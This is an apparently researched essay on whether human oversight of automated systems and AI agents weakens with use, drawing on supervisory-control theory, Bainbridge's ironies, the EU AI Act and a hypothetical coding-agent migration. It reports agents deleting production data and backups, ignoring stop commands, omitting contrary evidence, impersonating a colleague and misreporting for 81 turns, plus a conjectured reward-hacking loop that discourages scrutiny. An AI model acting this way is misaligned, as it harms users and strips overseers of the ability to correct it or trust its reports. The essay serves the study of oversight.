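# Does human supervision of automated systems stay effective when the systems change how their operators think?

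## What supervising an automated system requires

In human supervision of an automated system, a machine carries out a task while a person, the operator, watches it and may step in. Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own actions and tools. The operator's purpose is largely the same in all these settings, which is to notice when the machine fails and correct the problem.

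A developer might ask a coding agent to move a customer database to a new format, which the agent does by editing files and running commands on her computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long required the user's approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, as the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Under that setting, the developer reads each command and approves or refuses it. Nearly all of the commands are harmless, but one might delete the live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have by default sent actions to an automatic classifier instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems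 that customers use.

The developer can refuse any command. But after approving two hundred sound ones, she may not read the next closely enough to refuse it when she should, and after a year of leaving such work to the agent, she may not recognise what was wrong with a bad command. More generally, using an automated system may change the operator's attention, skill and judgement, so that supervision weakens as people come to rely on the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a version of this worry in 1983.

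### Sheridan's five functions

Engineers call the developer's position supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns. This account comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. The report's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the automatic closing of the door.

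The operator's work runs in a cycle. She first plans what the machine should do and when it should stop. The developer, for example, decides that the agent may alter a copy of the database but not the live one. Next she teaches the machine the plan (the 1984 report uses "instruct"). For an AI agent, this means configuring and prompting it, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). Then she monitors whether the work is going as intended and makes small adjustments. For the developer, this includes reading the commands as they come up. When something goes wrong, she intervenes by refusing a command, or by halting the agent and restoring a backup by hand. Last, she learns from what happened, and next time she blocks deletions from the outset.

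Sheridan and Hennessy describe these functions as feeding back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a very short loop, intervention leads back to new instructions over a somewhat longer loop, and learning changes planning only at long intervals. An operator who never sees a failure therefore can neither intervene in it nor learn from it, so her next plan will have the same flaw. A Sheridan text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six functions, adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful because an operator may see that something is wrong without knowing what.

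Baum and colleagues also consider monitoring the hardest function to perform well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. They add that better concentration would not solve a second problem. People deploy an agent so that it can work without them, and they lose more of that benefit the more closely they watch each step. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she reviewed every item, she would be back to making each decision herself. They infer that supervision has to shift towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Their argument is philosophical, and it relies on earlier research for the claim that vigilance erodes, which they do not measure themselves.

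### What the operator needs

Supervision is effective when the operator notices consequential failures, understands them and can correct them in time. To do this, she needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, be able to change it, and have enough time.

A supervisor can understand what an action does without seeing that the system is about to take it. The developer may know what a deletion command does but see only a prompt to run a script, with no view of the deletion command inside it. Providing more information does not always solve this problem. Because an operator cannot be aware of every event in a complex system, Sheridan and Hennessy ask designers to provide all the information that a decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form. They also ask for alerts to conditions that need attention and some indication of what each possible course of action would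 lead to.

People who supervise an automated system can have formal authority to override it but little practical ability to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

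The relevant time is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment when someone can prevent its harm. If the first sign of trouble is the deletion command itself, the developer's window closes when she clicks "approve". A fault that slowly corrupts new records might leave her a day.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) divide the requirements differently, into four conditions. The first two are causal power and epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. The other two concern the operator's own state. The third is self-control, which includes the capacity to keep paying attention. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. The fourth is "fitting intentions",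 meaning that the operator has to want to reduce the risk.

The worry about long use applies most to self-control, because the operator has to stay attentive hour after hour, whereas an employer can install a stop button once. Fitting intentions matter here because an operator who lacks them can look inattentive from outside. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review. EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that put the volume of notices above their accuracy. The employees' records would show rapid, near-automatic approval even if the software had not changed how they thought. Researchers therefore have to rule out workload, targets and fear of blame before they infer from poor checking that the operator has changed.

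### The vocabulary of failure

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means, and what it will probably do next. A developer who has it knows that the agent is copying the customer table, that the original is still intact, and that the next step will delete it.

An operator who has been watching instead of doing may take over more slowly or less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, a developer who halts an agent at its fortieth step might need twenty minutes to work out which files it has changed. EDPS gives a more serious example of a failed takeover, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and investigators found that distraction impaired her ability to act in time. The crash therefore cannot show how well an attentive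 but passive driver would have done.

Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. For example, after an agent has proposed sound commands all morning, a developer might approve the next one while answering her email. Approval fatigue is a related problem in which an operator checks requests for permission less carefully after answering many of them. It could in principle occur even with an agent that has a poor record, since the number of requests is enough to produce it.

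Operators show automation bias when they follow a system's output, or miss a problem it fails to flag, because they didn't weigh the available evidence. For example, a developer might accept a change because the agent's summary lists all tests as passed, although the log on the same screen lists two failures. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use the term more narrowly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, so missing a problem because no warning came would count as complacency.

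Over-reliance means accepting a system's work when the operator should have rejected or checked it, as when a developer releases the agent's payment code untested and it charges customers twice. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call this misuse and say it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Relying on a system is not a mistake in itself. As Sheridan and Hennessy observe, operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, but it may be more or less trustworthy than they think, and an operator who trusts it too little wastes time re-checking sound work.

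Skill decay, which doctors call deskilling, is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period without practice. A developer who has left every database migration to a coding agent for a year may find that she can no longer write one herself when the agent is unavailable.

### Good judgement and mere suspicion

Suppose three developers each review a hundred commands, of which ten are dangerous. Anna refuses eight of the dangerous ones and nine of the ninety safe ones. Ben also refuses eight dangerous commands, but he refuses forty-five safe ones too. Carla refuses only four dangerous commands and one safe one.

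In signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for analysing such decisions, each refusal of a dangerous command is a hit and each refusal of a safe one is a false alarm. Researchers use the rates of both to calculate a person's sensitivity, which is how well they tell faulty from sound output, and their criterion, which is how much evidence of a fault they require before objecting. Anna and Ben have the same hit rate, but Anna is far more sensitive, because Ben gets his hits by objecting to half of all commands. Carla catches half as many dangerous commands as Anna, but by the usual calculation she tells dangerous commands from safe ones about as well. She catches fewer because she requires more evidence before she refuses.

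Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend this framework for studying people who check AI outputs, and they extend it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To apply it to unfair outputs, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise researchers can't tell which objections were hits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two quantities to language models that oversee other systems' recommendations.

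This distinction affects how to fix poor supervision. Carla might need only a reminder of the consequences of a deletion, while Ben needs better information or more training. The distinction also matters when interpreting approval records, because an operator who approves nearly everything may be inattentive or may be reviewing nearly faultless work. To find out which, researchers plant known faults, called seeded errors, in a system's output and check whether the operator catches them.

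### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the current wording of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, high-risk AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The list does not include time to review the output. The article also names automation bias, and requires that operators be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

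Awareness is a modest requirement, because a person can know about the tendency and still approve the two-hundredth prompt without checking it. The article also sets no rate at which operators must catch errors. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by focusing on providers (the companies that supply the systems), does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context can matter a good deal. EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who began using an algorithm in 2017 to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but in practice frequently followed the algorithm. EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

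None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products under Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original general date as 2 August 2026 and lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. A coding agent working on a shop's customer database would not ordinarily fall within any of these fields.

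### Four things that studies measure

Research on supervision reports several kinds of result, and it is easy to take one for another.

| What researchers measure | How they can measure it | The developer's case | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention during monitoring | Track where operators look, or how often they notice a fault while busy with other work | Does she read the command at all? | Whether she would understand it |
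| Unaided skill | Take the system away and test the person | Can she write the migration herself? | Whether she would spot the agent's mistake |
| Judgement of a given output | Present sound and faulty outputs and count hits and false alarms | Asked about this command, does she refuse it? | Whether she would look so closely on a working day |
| Result of person and machine together | Compare the pair with the person alone and the machine alone | Does the database arrive intact more often? | What happens when the machine fails badly |

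*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between three things oversight can achieve, from least to most demanding: handover, error detection and synergy. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This requires situation awareness and, if she must finish the job herself, the skill to do it unaided. Error detection requires her to judge the system's outputs. In synergy, the person and machine together achieve a better result than either would alone, which requires her to accept good outputs as well as correct bad ones.

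The joint results of an operator and a system can improve while the operator's own skill declines. A developer working with a reliable agent may deliver better software each year while becoming less able to write it herself, and an average of their joint results would show only the improvement. Her decline becomes a failure of supervision when she needs the lost skill to recognise a fault or to repair it in the time available.

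## The theoretical case that supervision weakens with use

### A supervisor with a fixed rule

Control engineers also use "supervisory control" for a mathematical theory separate from Sheridan's account. Ramadge and Wonham began the theory in the 1980s and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). It deals with systems that change through distinct events, such as a machine breaking down or a data packet arriving. A supervisor can block controllable events at any time but cannot block uncontrollable ones. It decides which controllable events to allow next based on the sequence of events so far. Because it can only permit or block events, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) call it a "disabling agent" in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. A developer who approves or refuses an agent's commands is in much the same position.

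Suppose that an agent migrating a database copies the customer table (c) and then deletes the original (d), but the copy may become corrupted in between (f). The migration can run as c d or as c f d. The developer can block c and d but not f, and she wants to allow the deletion only when the copy is sound. Her set of permitted sequences, K, therefore contains c, c f and c d, plus the empty sequence in which nothing has happened yet. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) restate the classical result that a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and observable.

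K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. In symbols, KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, where L is the set of all sequences that can physically occur and KΣᵤ is the set of permitted sequences, each followed by one uncontrollable event. The developer's K is controllable because corruption after copying gives c f, which she permits. If a script deleted the original without asking, d would also be uncontrollable, and K would no longer be controllable. Nothing could then stop the deletion after c f, so her only safe rule would be to forbid the copying.

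K is observable if, whenever two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, the same decision about the next controllable event is right for both. A developer who can see the corruption, f, allows the deletion, d, after c and blocks it after c f. If she can't see f, both sequences look like c, so she has to make the same decision after both, and no rule produces K. She can approve every deletion and sometimes lose data, or refuse every deletion and never finish the migration.

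Engineers use the theory to generate control software automatically. *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) explains that they assume the supervisor reacts fast enough. The supervisor is a function that assigns a decision to every sequence of events it might observe. The decision can depend on the whole history, but the function and the list of events it can observe stay the same.

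A human supervisor may not be this consistent. The developer might refuse the deletion in January and approve it in July after seeing the same sequence. If she has stopped reading the output, a corruption warning is in effect an unobservable event, and she can no longer enforce a K that she could enforce before. If she reads too slowly to stop the deletion, it is in effect uncontrollable. The claim is that using the system causes these changes. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes constant human capacity as the "prevailing assumption" and treats a measurable decline in review performance as a hypothesis that could turn out false.

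An operator's rule can change without getting worse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends variability in human performance as an "indispensable asset" without which few of the usual safety measures would work. An operator who departs from her habits may catch a fault that no designer foresaw. The case that supervision weakens with use therefore depends on reasons why exposure to automation would make the operator's rule worse, and Bainbridge gave several.

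### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and reports no original experiment. Bainbridge says designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argues that automation takes away what the operator needs for both jobs.

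She begins with manual skill. In studies of operators moving a process from one level to another, experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which takes more skill than running it normally.

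Operators' knowledge of the process also depends on practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this experience. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

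An operator who controls a process by hand also keeps a mental picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions she has already worked out. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately from an automatic system has no time to build it and must act on minimal information.

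Bainbridge concludes from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

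Her final premise is that if a company installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, even an alert and practised operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and the company has already concluded that human judgement is inadequate for this task. Bainbridge calls monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task". Together, the premises imply that only someone already controlling the process could do the monitor's job. They also lead to what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene.

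Experiments support Bainbridge's premises about attention and about the difference between novices and experts. From these she infers that monitoring turns an expert back into a novice, but she cites no study that followed operators as they moved from manual control to monitoring. She also cites a result that partly conflicts with this inference. Pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think.

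Not all of her premises carry over to AI agents. A developer's work does not depend on delicate hand movements that deteriorate without practice. Mackworth's result does not directly apply either, because it concerns watching a display on which nothing happens, while an agent may ask for approval every minute. The points about knowledge and the current state of the work carry over better, since the developer has to judge a migration that she neither designed nor carried out. The impossible task arises wherever an agent writes better code than the person reviewing it.

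### The argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's reasoning in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on other researchers' findings. They argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents need supervision while they work because nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, so testing before release cannot cover them, and reviewing only the final output misses errors made along the way. The supervisor is usually the user, who is also trying to get her own task done. Plans, tool calls and reasoning traces appear faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept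 the user in practice.

Training on human feedback can create a feedback loop that Bainbridge's argument doesn't include. Developers commonly train language models on such feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents partly by how users respond to them. An alert operator might refuse a weak plan, while a tired one approves it because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards whatever produced it, such as a confident summary or a simplified plan that is easy to skim. Operators then scrutinize such outputs even less, so their next approvals are a poorer guide to quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer measures approval and approval differs from what she wants, which is correct action that someone has properly checked. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits a gap of this kind.

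The steps of this argument have different kinds of support.

| Step | What Mitchell and colleagues offer for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operators face more material than they can review, and tire of approving | Developers' accounts and vendors' descriptions of approval fatigue | Evidence, much of it self-report |
| Extended use weakens attention, skill and critical thinking | Research on automation and on people using generative AI | Evidence, mostly from tasks other than supervising agents |
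| Weakened operators approve more faulty work | Studies of over-reliance and of developers' shortcuts | Partly evidence; the link to earlier exposure is an inference |
| Careless approvals shape later training | The general practice of training on human feedback | Evidence for the practice, conjecture about the effect |
| Trained systems win approval by discouraging scrutiny | Findings that users prefer and trust flattering models | Conjecture by analogy |
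| The new outputs weaken operators further | The combination of the earlier steps | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop conditionally and label their diagram of it "potential". They cite no deployment in which anyone has observed the whole loop. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, but they report no results. They also suggest that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures. Other researchers have found agents concealing failures, but those findings do not show that the agents had learned an operator's habits.

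The argument also depends on how much human approvals influence training. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. This supports the premise that human judgement often defines success, but the evaluation might be careful grading by experts, and it might not be used in training. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models, which they regard as a further loss of human correction. That shift would also weaken their loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

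Others have made similar arguments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review, and includes approval fatigue and skill decay among the results. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the feel for what a contract has left out. The article says that in many cases today the person in the loop could no longer do the job unaided, but gives no data for this.

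### How many failures get past the operator

The same article also claims that "Capability and oversight risk rise together." This does not follow from the argument, even if every premise about the operator is true. How many failures get through depends on the system as well as on the person:

undetected failures = system failure rate × chance that the operator misses a failure

Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 5% of its actions to 1%, while the share of failures the developer catches falls from 80% to 15%. Undetected failures fall slightly, from 1.0% of actions (5% × 20%) to 0.85% (1% × 85%), even though her supervision has become much worse. The table shows this invented case per 10,000 actions and adds an assumption about how many of the failures are severe.

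| Per 10,000 actions | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 | 100 |
| Failures the developer catches | 400 | 15 |
| Undetected failures | 100 | 85 |
| Severe failures | 50 | 40 |
| Undetected severe failures | 10 | 34 |

In this example, undetected failures could not have increased over the same number of actions. Even if the developer had caught nothing, the later agent would have produced only 100, the same as before. In general, the rate of undetected failures rises only if the operator's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the system's failure rate shrinks. Here the miss rate grew 4.25 times while the failure rate shrank fivefold. If the failure rate had fallen only to 2%, the same decline in supervision would have raised undetected failures from 1% to 1.7% of actions. But the number of undetected failures can rise even when their rate falls. If the developer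 responds to a better agent by giving it twice as much work, 0.85% of 20,000 actions is 170 undetected failures, compared with 100 originally.

The conclusion changes further if the remaining failures are severe. In the table, the agent's makers have removed most of the minor failures but few of the severe ones. Undetected severe failures rise from 10 to 34, even though the agent makes fewer severe failures overall. If a severe failure does a hundred times as much harm as a minor one, the total harm from undetected failures more than triples.

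There is some reason to expect this pattern. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which leaves the operator with the worst cases. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events that demand deep familiarity. Neither paper measures how severity changes as systems improve. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

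Another complication is that the operator may come to miss the same things as the system. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this. Let b(x) be the chance that a system makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. Across all situations, the rate of undetected errors is

E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

where E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail in the same situations. Multiplying the two average rates therefore gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. The simpler identity above remains true, but its miss rate has to be the rate for the failures this particular system makes.

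This can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that the agent's failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, and that the developer misses 40% of faults that a tester has planted evenly across ordinary and obscure cases. Multiplying the two gives an undetected failure rate of 0.8%, down from 1.0%. But if half of the agent's work is ordinary and half obscure, and it fails in 0.4% of ordinary cases and 3.6% of obscure ones, and she misses 10% of the planted faults in ordinary cases and 70% in obscure ones, the true rate is 1.28%, which is worse than before. Ghanem measures the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. The result here is 1.6, and a value of 1 would indicate independence.

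Using a system could increase the overlap. Ghanem observes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model told to look for one kind of problem may omit an unexpected hazard, and that a person who trusts the model will then have difficulty noticing the omission. The two lapses of attention could compound in this way, but no measurement of operators supports the argument. Some overlap would exist anyway, because certain situations are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. To attribute overlap to exposure, researchers would have to show that it grew as the operator used the system.

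### Adaptation and rational neglect

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the present difficulties with agents may be temporary because people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also point to users' reports of failing attention and to reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

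These replies show that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but they don't show that people can't learn to do it. We can't tell from reports in the first years of a technology whether a decline is lasting or part of a period of adjustment, and reduced brain connectivity doesn't measure how many faults people miss. Other kinds of automation provide some longer-term evidence. Almost thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where her ironies persisted. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that operators may try to keep their skills if their employer lets them.

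A stronger reply to the objection is that adaptation needs feedback. People learn that a search engine is unreliable on some topic by seeing bad results. In the example above, the developer used to catch 400 failures per 10,000 actions and now catches 15, so she has far fewer chances to learn what the agent's failures look like. Some of the 85 she misses will show up later as broken records or complaints, and she can learn from those if somebody traces them to the agent. Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as planted errors and regular work without the agent, would supply some of the missing feedback or practice.

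According to the rational neglect objection, operators do check less, but this is not a fault. Suppose that a careful check takes one minute and catches 80% of failures, and that an undetected failure takes an hour to repair. When the agent fails 5% of the time, checking an action saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of repair time, well over the minute spent checking. At a 1% failure rate, it saves only about half a minute, so the developer does better to stop checking. Her catch rate would then fall sharply even though her attention and skill had not changed.

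People seem to reason this way some of the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that participants adjusted their oversight of AI to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. They readily accepted low-stakes output and were more careful when the stakes were higher. But some participants described lapses they had not noticed at the time. They could also keep prompting and approving while attending only to whether the final result worked. Rational neglect explains the deliberate reductions in oversight but not the unnoticed lapses.

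The developer can also get the estimates in this calculation wrong. If one failure in a hundred loses her a hundred hours instead of one, the average loss per failure roughly doubles, and a one-minute check is worthwhile again, though only just. To work this out, she needs to know how often severe failures happen, and she learns less about that when she checks less. Her estimate of the failure rate may also be out of date after the agent's maker releases a new version.

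Checking may also keep the developer in practice, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Each skipped check can be reasonable on its own, yet together they can leave her unable to check well when the stakes rise. If her neglect was purely rational, she could return to careful review when the agent started work on the payment system and catch about as many faults as before. But if her skill had decayed, she would miss faults she used to catch, even if she read every command.

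## How a multi-step agent can influence its operator before anyone can intervene

### A run of forty steps

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks a coding agent to move her shop's customer table to a new format and then clean up. The agent takes forty steps over half an hour.

| Step | Minute | What the agent does | How the developer could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0–4 | Reads the database and the shop's code | Stop the run, though nothing has gone wrong |
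| 7 | 4 | Proposes a plan, which includes merging customer records that share an email address | Reject or change the plan |
| 8–20 | 5–14 | Copies the table, converts the copy and tests it, asking permission for twelve harmless commands | Refuse a command |
| 21 | 15 | Writes a log showing 50,000 records before conversion and 48,700 after, and a summary that reads "duplicates merged, all tests passed" | Open the log and stop the run |
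| 22–33 | 16–24 | Updates the shop's code, asking permission for ten more harmless commands | Refuse a command |
| 34–37 | 25–28 | Asks permission to switch the live shop to the new table, then checks that its pages load | Refuse, or switch back |
| 38 | 29 | Asks permission to run a clean-up script, which deletes the old table and its backups | Refuse |
| 39–40 | 30 | Reports that the migration is complete | Review the result |

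The plan merges accounts that share an email address, but some of them belong to different people, such as married couples, so the merge destroys 1,300 genuine accounts. The developer approves the plan at step 7 because old databases often contain duplicates. She then answers 24 requests for permission, and only the last concerns something she can't undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan, confirming a transaction and inspecting a result give a person different information and impose different delays and workloads.

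Agent failures often start early in a run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents on command-line tasks, averaging about 35 steps each. In those runs, failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, or about step 7 of 40, and the median gap between fault and visible failure was two thirds of the run. An AI model made these annotations, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. However, in 59% of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, the model placed the start of the fault within one step of the point human labellers had marked as decisive.

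### The timing condition

The developer can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < intervention window

The next table applies the condition to two of the agent's actions, with invented times for the developer. It assumes that the old table survives for a day after the first complaint and that the clean-up script runs without approval. The nine-second figure comes from a real case in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its analysis of 695 incidents from two public databases.

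| | Switching the shop to the new table (reversible) | Deleting the old table (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of failure | A customer complains | The script starts |
| Time to notice | 40 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Time to understand | 30 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Time to act | 10 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Total | 80 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Intervention window | 24 hours | 9 seconds |

The developer has no realistic chance of stopping the deletion. She has ample time to reverse the switch, but she can do so only while the old table exists. In the forty-step run, the agent asks to delete that table four minutes after the switch, before any customer is likely to complain. If she approves, she loses the ability to switch back before she has a reason to.

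The time she has to respond to the deletion also depends on what counts as the first sign. If the first sign is the log at step 21, she has 14 minutes. If she needs ten of those minutes to trace the missing records, the longer window helps only if she opens the log within about four minutes of its appearing.

A request for permission can give the operator time to intervene, because the agent waits for an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends such requests before high-impact actions, along with a way to undo actions where technically feasible. To limit delays, it proposes suspending only the work that depends on the action awaiting approval. The agent has to ask before it acts, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request made after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

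An operator may also notice a problem in time and still be unable to stop it. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox and kept going after repeated commands to stop. They coded 81 of the 695 incidents as involving insufficient control, meaning that users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. These counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they don't show how common such failures are.

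### Five routes to the operator's judgement

At step 38 the agent waits for permission, so the developer has as long as she wants to review the request. Whether she uses that time depends on what she believes about it, and the first 37 steps may have shaped that belief in five ways. The agent doesn't have to intend any of them. For example, its plan can be wrong because the data was misleading, and its summary can omit something because the developer asked for short summaries.

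The agent's plan can frame the task so that a loss looks like success. Because the plan lists "merge duplicates", the developer expects a smaller table at step 21 and doesn't see the 1,300 missing records as a problem. This affects the outcome only if she judges later steps against the plan instead of her own goal, and would probably have noticed the problem had she planned the work herself. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) offers a conceptual framework, not an experimental result, in which an AI system can gain more say over an activity by framing the problem, supplying the criteria for success or recommending when to stop, even if its share of the work hardly changes. The experienced developers mentioned earlier are closer to this case, since they took an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues also cite findings that people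 agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Neither finding shows how a plan affects the way a person interprets thirty later steps.

The agent also selects what the developer sees. At step 21 she gets the summary, but she would have to open a log to see the record counts. The summary contains nothing false by the terms of the plan, but omitting the counts matters if they would have changed her decision and she has no other source for them. Agents do omit such information. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, evidence against the error appeared before the visible failure. In 41 of those, at least one agent had received the evidence, but no agent ever mentioned it. No people took part in these runs, so the results don't establish whether an operator would have acted on the evidence. Wang and colleagues do report cases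 involving users. One person asked an agent to clean up a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Such reports establish that people sometimes lack the information, but not that they would have checked a list of files if they had one.

Over a longer run, the agent's summaries can become the developer's only source of information about what happened. By step 38 she remembers step 21 as the point where the agent merged the duplicates, because that is what she read. If a summary is wrong about something important and she never checks the underlying record, she will be misled. Agents do produce misleading accounts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner",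 sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, so a manager who read only its reports would have blamed Alex.

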